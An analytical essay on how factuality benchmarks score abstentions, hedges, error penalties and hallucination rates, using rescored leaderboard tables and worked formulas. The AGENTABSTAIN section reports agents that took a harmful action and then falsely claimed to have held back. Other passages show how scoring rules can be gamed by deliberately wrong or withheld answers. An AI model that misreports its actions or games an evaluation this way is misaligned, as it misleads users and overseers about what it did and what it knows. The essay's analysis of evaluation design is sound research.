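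Adding a correctness term doesn't fix every proper rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that under the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, a model can still benefit from giving a deliberately wrong answer with near-zero confidence. Suppose a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, and a right answer earns a 1-point bonus. Giving that answer with an honest 10% confidence scores about −0.2 points on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Scores built up from thresholds, including the logarithmic one that Wu and colleagues derive, avoid this problem because at every threshold a right answer scores at least as much as an abstention, and an abstention scores at least as much as a wrong answer.

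The averaged score also handles two cases in which calibration error misleads. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and always states 0% has the largest possible error. Both get 0.5 on the averaged score, the same as a model that always abstains. This is reasonable because anyone who relied on the stated confidence would ignore every answer from either model.

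### No single penalty fits every use

The main objection to penalising errors is that nobody can say what the penalty, L, should be. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the expansion of an acronym does less harm than making up an elevator's weight limit. Overstating that limit is also worse than understating it. The net score, the share right minus the share wrong, uses L = 1, so it encourages guessing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is too low for a question about a dose of medicine and may be too high for a pub quiz.

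In September 2026 Ravikumar proposed publishing results across all thresholds, so that readers can look up the ranking at their own cost of an error. As his formula shows, any scores for right, wrong and abstained reduce to a single threshold, provided that an abstention scores at least as much as a wrong answer and less than a right one. A sweep from 0 to 1 therefore covers every reasonable choice. It also requires no further testing. If wrong answers score 0, a model's score at threshold t is

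share right + t × share abstained

which is a straight line from the model's accuracy at t = 0 to 1 minus its error rate at t = 1.

Ravikumar illustrates the idea by rescoring the results that Wei and colleagues published for eight models on SimpleQA in 2024. The models are now of historical interest only, but rescoring changes their ranking a great deal. The table lists the models in order of accuracy. The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last two give each model's rank. At L = 1, only about one point separates third place from fifth.

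| Model | Right | Attempted | Right when attempted | Rank at L = 1 | Rank at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 90.8 | 47.0 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 60.4 | 38.9 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 99.1 | 8.7 | 8 | 8 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 71.5 | 11.3 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 4 | 1 |
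| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 24.7 | 20.6 | 5 | 2 |

GPT-4o ranks second by accuracy but sixth at L = 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. At L = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first and o1-preview falls to fifth.

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first at L = 2 because it seldom answered, not because it chose its questions well. It was right on only 23% of the questions it attempted, and o1-preview on 47%. Both rates are well below the 67% threshold at L = 2, so every model loses points by answering, and the models that answer least lose least. At a threshold of 25%, o1-preview would score about 27 and Claude 3 Sonnet about −1.

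Publishing a sweep also doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold, because many readers will want one number. The obvious choice is the average over all thresholds. If a model's responses don't change with the threshold, this average is the share of questions it answers correctly plus half the share it abstains on. That equals its score at t = 0.5, so the average ranks models in the same order as the net score. The average behind the Brier score is different because the model answers at some thresholds and abstains at others.

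Rescoring doesn't change the models' responses, as Ravikumar acknowledges, so a model that would have abstained more often if it had known about a high penalty gets no credit. To measure whether models adjust to the penalty, researchers have to state it in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with discrete answers, so it leaves open how to give partial credit for hedges or long texts. The proposal also depends on an accurate answer key. He cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If a model answered every question correctly but was marked wrong wherever there was an error, it would score only 93.5%. At any threshold above that, or a penalty above about 14, it would do worse than a model that always abstained. A test for medical or legal use, where high penalties make the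 most sense, therefore needs an unusually accurate answer key.

### When a model that never answers comes first

In the 2024 results, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come first at both penalties. Four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also scored below zero on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9. All 12 versions of smaller open models in Moon's tests on other short factual questions scored below zero at t = 0.75. A scoring system that ranks a model that never answers above all of these can look absurd.

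Ravikumar replies that the result is correct as advice but useless as a measure of ability. Always abstaining ranks first only when no model's attempted answers are right often enough to meet the threshold. Someone with such a threshold would be better off using none of the models, at least for questions of that kind. At lower thresholds, the better models score higher than always abstaining, and a sweep across thresholds shows where this happens.

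This reply seems right. Readers of a table can treat zero as a reference line and ignore the imaginary model that sits on it.

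## How do current factuality benchmarks count abstentions?

Most popular benchmarks give an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Factuality benchmarks usually report a figure that treats the two differently, but often only as a secondary result. AA-Omniscience is an exception, since its main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from widely used leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response on a scale, so an abstention can earn some credit, though possibly less than an answer with errors.

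Some of the ten don't test factual knowledge, so the 90% figure somewhat overstates the problem. In SWE-bench, models write software changes, and a programmer can discard a change that fails its tests. Artificial Analysis makes a similar distinction in the launch article for its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025), where it says models should never make up facts, but attempts that might not work are useful in coding. The exception for coding doesn't apply to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its newer version, HLE-Diamond, prompts models for a confidence score with every answer, but the score Artificial Analysis reports is still the share of right answers, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

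### TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FACTS

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It counts a response as truthful if it contains no false statement, so a model that always wrote "no comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. It therefore scores informativeness separately and also reports the share of responses that are both truthful and informative. This combined share instead penalizes an abstention as much as a false answer.

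For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model gets right, the share of its attempted questions that it gets right, and an F-score that combines the two. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions that researchers at Google released in 2025, has the same three figures. Accuracy on attempted questions favours extreme caution, since a model that answered a single question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which simplifies to

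F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Suppose a model attempts one more question and has a probability p of getting it right. On average, this adds 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so F rises if 2p is greater than F, or

p > F/2

On OpenAI's figures from earlier, GPT-5 Mini attempted 48% of the SimpleQA questions and got 22% of all the questions right. Its F-score is 44/148, or about 0.30, so its score would rise if it answered any further question on which its chance of being right was above 15%, half the F-score. Since F can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%. The threshold is also lower for worse models, which seems backwards, because an answer needs to be equally reliable whichever model gives it.

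Google DeepMind's FACTS leaderboard, from December 2025, ranks models by their average accuracy over several tests, so declining to answer lowers a model's score as much as a wrong answer does. The leaderboard also reports a hedging rate, roughly how often a model declines to commit to an answer. Readers can use this rate to tell a cautious model from one that is often wrong, but it isn't included in the average.

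The table shows when one more answer would improve each score.

| Score | Answering one more question helps if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (SimpleQA, FACTS and most other tests) | 0% |
| Truthful responses (TruthfulQA) | Never helps |
| Truthful and informative responses (TruthfulQA) | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (SimpleQA) | The model's current accuracy on attempted questions |
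| F-score (SimpleQA) | Half the model's current F-score |
| Net score (AA-Omniscience) | 50% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | Never helps |

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Models have to answer without search or other tools.

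According to the prompt, admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. But the size of the penalty isn't given, so a model can't work out from the prompt that answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%.

A grader labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted responses, the main score is

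net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues call this score the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score. It builds on a suggestion by Wei and colleagues to deduct an adjustable penalty, L, for each wrong answer, and sets L to 1. Partially correct answers score zero, like abstentions.

When the benchmark was released, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36, behind Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for each wrong answer. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

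No real model came close to always abstaining, since even the one that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Halving the penalty would also lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, which would be an improvement if most users would accept an answer with a 40% chance of being right.

The low scores at release also reflect the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. The company announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, but that result is for difficult questions and is little guide to how often the same models are wrong in ordinary use. The questions may also suit OpenAI's models, because GPT-5 wrote and filtered them. GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but this could equally reflect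 its knowledge.

### The denominator of the hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so correct answers don't appear in the denominator. A model that never abstains can therefore have a rate near 100% even if it is nearly always right.

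GPT-5.5's scores can be used to check the definition. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed it with an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 20. It must therefore have got 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrong. Dividing this 37% by the 43% it didn't get right gives 86%, which matches the hallucination rate The Decoder reported. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* (2026) gives a more exact rate of 85.53%, although for a slightly lower reasoning setting.

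The 86% rate shows that GPT-5.5 hardly ever declined to answer; at most 6% of its responses were abstentions. It doesn't mean that most of the model's answers were false, since about 61% were right, leaving aside partially correct ones.

The same arithmetic recovers the shares for other models. Writing N for the net score and H for the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of right answers is

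right = (N + H) / (1 + H)

The next table applies this to the two models that ranked above GPT-5.5 in April. The shares are percentages of all questions and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 | 36% |
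| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got almost as many questions right as GPT-5.5 and far fewer wrong. GPT-5.5 would rank above Gemini only for users who would accept an answer with less than about a 10% chance of being right. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of the three, but it would overtake Gemini only for users who require a chance of roughly 80% or more, and at that threshold all three models score below zero.

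A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model learns something. Suppose it answers 40 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines 40. Its rate is the 20 errors divided by the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, even though it makes the same number of errors and is more useful.

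"Hallucination rate" also means different things in different documents. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's testing and safety, gave hallucination rates for SimpleQA as a share of all questions. GPT-5 Mini's rate was 26% and o4-mini's was 75%. With AA-Omniscience's denominator, the rates are 33% and 99%. Google's November 2025 benchmark table for Gemini 3 Pro gave only one percentage for SimpleQA Verified, so readers couldn't tell how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined.

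### From 4.8 to 44, and a new version

The best net score rose quickly in the benchmark's first year.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Most of the rise in scores on version 1 seems to come from models knowing more rather than abstaining more. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind GPT-6 Astra, with a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, so it must have got about 24% wrong. That is 31 points more right answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but only 7 points fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 also left at most 9% of the questions unanswered, and its hallucination rate works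 out at about 73%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 largely to knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

Part of the rise could come from changes to the test. Artificial Analysis has replaced the grader twice, most recently with GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. It reported that this switch moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index at the time, so its own scores could have moved more. Still, a change of grader is unlikely to explain a rise of nearly 40 points.

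Leaked questions are another possible cause, because the company had published 600 of the original 6,000. If a model had a net score of zero on those questions and then memorised all the answers, its overall net score would have risen by 10 points. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, leaves out the published questions, and Fable 5.1 scored 46 on it, 3 points more than before. This suggests that memorised answers had not added much to its score, though other changes in the new version could have offset a drop from removing the published questions.

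Those other changes also make the 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon hard to compare with the 44 for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns against direct comparisons. The leading models on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard on 1 November 2026 were as follows. Figures marked "about" come from the formulas above.

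| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 59% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | not among the top three | not among the lowest three |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | about 69% |

With 3,000 questions, a score like Fable 5.1's has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its 2-point gap to Opus 5.5 may be due to the choice of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead is less likely to be. It got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but only about 5% wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would still be the better choice for anyone willing to accept answers with less than about a 35% chance of being right.

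### Why one figure isn't enough

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A model that small can't know the answers to many expert-level questions, so it almost certainly got its low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

Less extreme cases are easier to miss. When the benchmark came out, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrong, more than it got right. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it may have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

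Accuracy has the opposite problem, as GPT-5.5 showed in April. The net score combines knowledge and caution in a fixed proportion, so a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores zero, as does a model that declines every question. To compare models under other penalties for wrong answers, readers need the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions. They can calculate the first two from the leaderboard's accuracy and net score, but the remaining share includes both abstentions and partially correct answers.

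Adding the separate figures together can create new problems. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Together they contribute

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

points out of 100. Take a model with 70% right, 25% wrong and 5% unanswered. It gets 7 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 25/30) = 0.83 for not hallucinating, or 7.83 in total. If it learns the answers to a fifth of the questions it had declined, it has 71% right, 25% wrong and 4% unanswered, and its total falls to 7.79.

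The total falls because the extra right answers shrink the denominator of the hallucination rate, and the resulting rise in that rate lowers the total by more than the gain in accuracy raises it. If the model instead corrected the same number of wrong answers, the total would rise to 7.96. The effect appears only in models that are accurate but seldom abstain, and Claude Fable 5.1's rounded figures put it at about the point where the effect begins. A developer could raise such a model's Intelligence Index score by having it decline some questions it would answer correctly.

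## How should hedged, neutral and partly correct answers be graded?

A test should record what a response claims separately from the confidence it expresses. Most factuality tests give each response a single label that ignores hedging. Tests of claims also need separate labels for the two kinds of neutral answer described earlier, "the evidence is divided" and "I cannot tell".

### "Probably 1912" and "1912 or 1913"

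Suppose the reference answer to a question is 1912. SimpleQA grades a complete answer the same way with or without a hedge, so "probably 1912" is correct and "probably 1913" is incorrect. "1912 or 1913" also seems to be incorrect, because Wei and colleagues' grading instructions give that grade to a response that lists three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, including the right pair.

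*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) changed this rule. Its instructions allow a response to mention several candidate answers if it eventually commits to one, and the grader judges that one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted. The table applies both sets of instructions to the example.

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1912." | Correct | Correct |
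| "Probably 1913." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "1912 or 1913." | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "1912 or 1913, but more likely 1912." | Unclear | Correct |
| "Around 1912." | Probably not attempted | Probably not attempted |

The fourth response is unclear under the original instructions because a grader could treat the mention of 1913 as a contradiction. The last row follows from an example in both sets, where "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference number.

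The new rule doesn't affect accuracy, since "1912 or 1913" earns nothing either way. But on a score that deducts L points for an error, the response goes from −L to 0. *Cortex* (2026) also changes SimpleQA's instructions, using a much shorter prompt that classifies incomplete answers as incorrect and vague ones as not attempted. A response that names Malia and expresses doubt about the other daughter fits both descriptions, but it is clearly not attempted under Wei and colleagues' instructions. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore comparable only if the grading prompt is the same.

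If a hedge excused a wrong answer, a model could put "perhaps" in front of everything and never be marked wrong. But ignoring hedges loses useful information. Suppose two models give the same answers to 100 questions and get 60 right. One writes "probably" before exactly the 40 wrong answers, and the other writes it before 40 answers chosen at random. Both score 60 correct and 40 incorrect, but only users of the first model would know which answers to check.

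Penalties for errors don't solve this. With an error penalty of L = 3, a model that is 60% sure of 1912 has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, whether it writes "1912" or "probably 1912", so it should abstain even if the user could easily check a tentative answer. The answer "1912 or 1913" rules out almost every year but never scores higher than "I don't know".

One remedy is to give half a point for a list of two candidates that includes the right one. Suppose a model gives 1912 a 50% chance and 1913 a 40% chance. With an error penalty of L = 1, the expected score is 0 for answering "1912" and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 for listing both years. Without the penalty, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.45, so adding the second year lowers the expected score. Partial credit for short lists therefore encourages them only if the test also penalises errors.

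### How consistently do graders read hedges?

Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 with each label, and disagreed with their grader on only two. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had the same grader label each response ten times, on a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose labels varied most. One of the four recurring patterns in these responses was hedges, soft refusals and pushback against the question.

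In one example, the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7. The model wrote that the series doesn't give an exact number but makes clear it was a very long time. A grader could call this incorrect, because the model denies that the answer exists, or not attempted, because it gives no number. Haas and colleagues added more examples of such evasions to their instructions. The random setting will have exaggerated the disagreement, so their exercise shows which responses cause disagreement but not how often.

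*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the grader can't tell whether a response matches the reference answer. It also averages three grades per response. Its hedging rate excludes hedged answers such as "probably 1912", which count as attempted.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether nine frontier models, used as graders, kept their verdicts. One task was to judge how much responses to political prompts hedged. Across all tasks, trivial changes, such as repeating the request or adding random characters, altered 2 to 9% of verdicts. Arguing with the graders had a larger effect. On the yes-or-no version of the hedging task, they changed 12% of verdicts when the researchers expressed mild doubt and 54% when told, falsely, that other reviewers disagreed. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its verdicts and Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 12.5%.

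The lower figures are a better guide to normal use, because nobody disputes the grader's verdicts in an ordinary benchmark and the researchers had selected material on which graders were likely to be unsure. The hedging task also had no accepted right answers, so a changed verdict wasn't necessarily worse. Still, differences this large between graders are a reason to check hedging labels with a second grader.

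### When a neutral answer pays

In Sathyanathan and colleagues' test of claims, a neutral response earns credit only if the claim is mixed. A neutral response therefore has the highest expected score only if "mixed" is the most likely label. For example, a model might give a claim a 0.5 chance of being true, 0.4 of being false and 0.1 of being mixed. Its expected score would be 0.5 points for agreeing, 0.4 for disagreeing and 0.1 for staying neutral, so its best choice would be to agree, even though it considers the claim no more likely to be true than not.

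The test could instead give neutral responses some credit, c, on true and false claims. Neutral would then beat agreeing if

0.1 + 0.9c > 0.5

which means c above 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. If m is the probability of "mixed" and q is the probability of the likeliest other label, the general condition is

c > (q − m)/(1 − m)

The problem with this solution is that "neutral" includes both abstentions and reports of divided evidence. At c = 0.5, the model's expected score for writing "the evidence is divided" is 0.55 points, even though it thinks that statement is 90% likely to be false. Readers might then believe that scientists disagree about a settled question. A test meant to reward admissions of ignorance should therefore not give the same credit for a claim about the evidence.

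Separate labels avoid this. The table shows one way to score them, with the same penalty L as before.

| Response | True claim | False claim | Mixed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | −L | −L |
| Disagrees | −L | 1 | −L |
| "The evidence is divided" | −L | −L | 1 |
| "I cannot tell" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This applies the earlier threshold rule to three possible answers. With a penalty of L = 1, the expected score for the model in the example is 0 for agreeing, −0.2 for disagreeing, −0.8 for reporting divided evidence and 0 for abstaining. With a larger penalty it should abstain, and with a smaller one it should agree. It should report divided evidence only when it assigns "mixed" a high enough probability to justify the risk of a penalty.

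Giving every error the same penalty may be too crude, since agreeing with a partly true claim is usually a smaller mistake than agreeing with a false one. A test could penalize smaller mistakes less, but it still needs a penalty for wrongly reporting that the evidence is divided. If that penalty were below about 0.11, the model in the example would again score higher by inventing a disagreement than by admitting that it can't tell.

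Getting the labels right is a harder problem. Sathyanathan and colleagues' grader did worst on "neutral", and splitting that label requires finer judgment. Some responses both report divided evidence and decline to judge, such as "the trials conflict, and I can't say which to believe". This should count as a report of divided evidence because the grader can check the claim about the trials. Researchers should compare a grader's labels with human labels on mixed claims before relying on them.

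### Asking for a probability, or reading one from the words

If the test asks for probabilities, a model doesn't have to choose a label. The test can score each claim by adding up the squared differences between the three stated probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, so lower totals are better. If the probabilities in the example are right, reporting them gives an expected total of 0.58, reporting a third for each label gives 0.67, and reporting certainty that the claim is true gives 1. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule.

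But people seldom ask a chatbot for percentages. A model could give a well-calibrated 60% when a test requires a percentage, yet write "1912" without any hedge to an ordinary user. Researchers have to interpret the wording of answers to measure the confidence users see.

Researchers could give each hedging phrase a fixed probability, but readers disagree about what the phrases mean. In the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. On the earlier 0-to-1 averaged score, a wrong answer described as "possible" would earn 0.49 if the word meant 17% and 0.10 if it meant 89%, so the grade would depend mostly on whose interpretation the researchers chose.

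The meaning of a hedge also depends on the subject. People read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, which is a problem for any fixed list of phrases. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt that extracts hedges from answers in a form that fits any sentence on any topic. The prompt's examples include "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind", neither of which corresponds to an obvious percentage on any topic.

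The evidence on readers is also old. The range for "possible" comes from work published in 1990, so it doesn't show how people interpret hedges from a chatbot, which may hedge routinely. Readers who see the same disclaimer under every answer will probably ignore it.

A simpler method is to grade correctness first and then compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) keeps SimpleQA's rule that a hedged wrong answer is wrong, so its correctness labels don't depend on the wording. Of the two imaginary models above, the one that hedges its errors would have 0% of its hedged answers right and 100% of its unhedged ones, while the other would have about 60% of each right. This comparison needs no dictionary of phrases, but it treats "I'm fairly sure" and "it's a wild guess" alike unless researchers sort hedges by strength.

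### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, argues that a test should also distinguish between leaning towards wrong answers and leaning towards "I don't know". His score uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every option in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". If c is the probability of the right answer, w the total for the wrong ones and k the probability of "I don't know", the score is

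DCS = (c − w) × (1 − k)

It ranges from −1 for complete confidence in wrong answers to 1 for complete confidence in the right one. A model that puts everything on "I don't know" scores 0. Burns gives this example:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.188 |
| Leans towards "I don't know" | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | +0.116 |

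The right answer is the most likely option for both models, so a test that grades only the top choice would give both full marks. The new score is useful because it separates them, but the net score can do this too if each model samples its answers according to its probabilities. The expected net score is then c − w, or −0.19 for the first model and +0.19 for the second. The factor 1 − k mainly pulls scores towards zero. A model with 0.5 on the right answer and 0.5 on "I don't know" scores only 0.25, although it puts no probability on false answers.

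The more serious problem is that the score rewards exaggeration. Suppose a model thinks one option has a 60% chance of being right and the only other option has 40%. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.2 when the first option is right and −0.2 when it isn't, for an average of 0.04. If it puts all the probability on the first option, it averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. In general, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the likeliest answer if its chance is above 50%, and on "I don't know" if it is below. A model trained to maximise this score would therefore learn to behave as it would under the net score, and would stop reporting the intermediate probabilities that the score is meant to capture.

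Burns says his score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. He argues that a factual question has one fixed answer, so the model has no frequency to report, and that the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour. But even if each fact is fixed, the answers a model gives with 60% confidence can still be right 60% of the time. The score may be a reasonable way to describe models that weren't trained on it, but it would make a poor training target.

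Burns tried it on six small models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative average. The highest average was 0.19, from Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. One of the six models was a reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B. The test uses the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options, so it probably shows little about the probabilities the model would assign after writing a reasoning trace.

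One result suggests that the probability a model gives to "I don't know" partly reflects the format of the question. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% accuracy on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect with two options per question, but its score was slightly positive, at 0.029. With no correct answers, a positive score is possible only if "I don't know" was the model's most likely option on some questions. Burns attributes the 0% to the model failing to follow the multiple-choice format. If so, the model got some of its credit for caution because it was confused about the task.

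### When an agent does nothing and says nothing

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such conventions affect a ranking, using 17 models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as changing a flight reservation. Each of the 263 tasks has a normal version and a version with a flaw, such as contradictory instructions. On the flawed version, the model should refuse or ask for clarification. It passes the pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

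In 17.8% of the runs on flawed versions, the model avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The main score counts this silent inaction as a failure. Liu and colleagues recalculated the results giving it half credit and full credit. The table shows the percentage of pairs that seven of the models passed.

| Model | Share of silent inaction | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
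|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6 | 59.4 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9 | 59.1 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 | 12.2 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 60.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.7 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| GLM-5 | 17.1 | 48.0 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6 | 33.5 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

Half credit hardly changes the ranking of all 17 models. The rank correlation with the original is 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Full credit lowers the correlation to 0.809. Kimi K2.5, the model that most often stopped without responding, gains 24.1 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 falls from second place to fifth.

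Opus's new rank means little by itself, because only 1.4 points separate second place from fifth and each original score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The larger change is at the top, where Opus is practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro when silent inaction earns nothing but trails it by more than 10 points when silent inaction earns full credit.

Liu and colleagues argue that a silent stop should get no credit because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. That justifies giving less than full credit, but not treating silence as no better than a harmful action. An agent that cancels a flight and can't find a replacement leaves the user worse off than one that silently does nothing, since the user would still have the original flight. Half credit seems easier to defend for tasks like this.

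In 2.6% of the runs, the model did the reverse, taking the harmful action and then claiming to have held back. A grader that read only the final message would have counted many of these runs as successful abstentions. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues therefore also check the record of what the model did.

### Omissions in long answers

In a long answer, a model can abstain on a point by leaving it out. Many tests split a long answer into individual claims and report its precision, the share of those claims that are true. If a model writes ten claims and eight are true, its precision is 80%. If it writes only the three claims it is surest of, and all are true, its precision rises to 100%, but the reader learns five fewer facts.

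*VeriFact* (2025) criticises existing tests for this emphasis on precision and builds sets of reference facts to measure what an answer leaves out. The usual measure is recall, which *LongRecall* (2025) defines as the share of reference facts that an answer covers. In the example, recall would fall from 80% to 30% if the true claims match the reference facts. But recall alone does not penalise a model for adding false claims, and the extra claims may cover another reference fact by luck.

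Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, combine the two concerns in a benchmark called GAMUT. It has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as how a pastry gets its layers. Each question has a checklist of what a complete answer should contain. On each item, a response earns 1 point if it meets the requirement, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it omits it, and loses 2 points if it contradicts it. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of items met, partly met, missing and contradicted, the score is

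(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

The benchmark calculates this separately for essential, valuable and background information, and weights the results at 60%, 30% and 10%.

If a response meets six of ten equally important items and omits the other four, it scores 0.6. Attempting one more item raises the score to 0.7 if the model gets it right and lowers it to 4/11, or about 0.36, if the response contradicts that item. The attempt therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 70%. On a long list, this threshold would rise from about 67% for a response that has scored nothing so far to close to 75% for a nearly perfect one.

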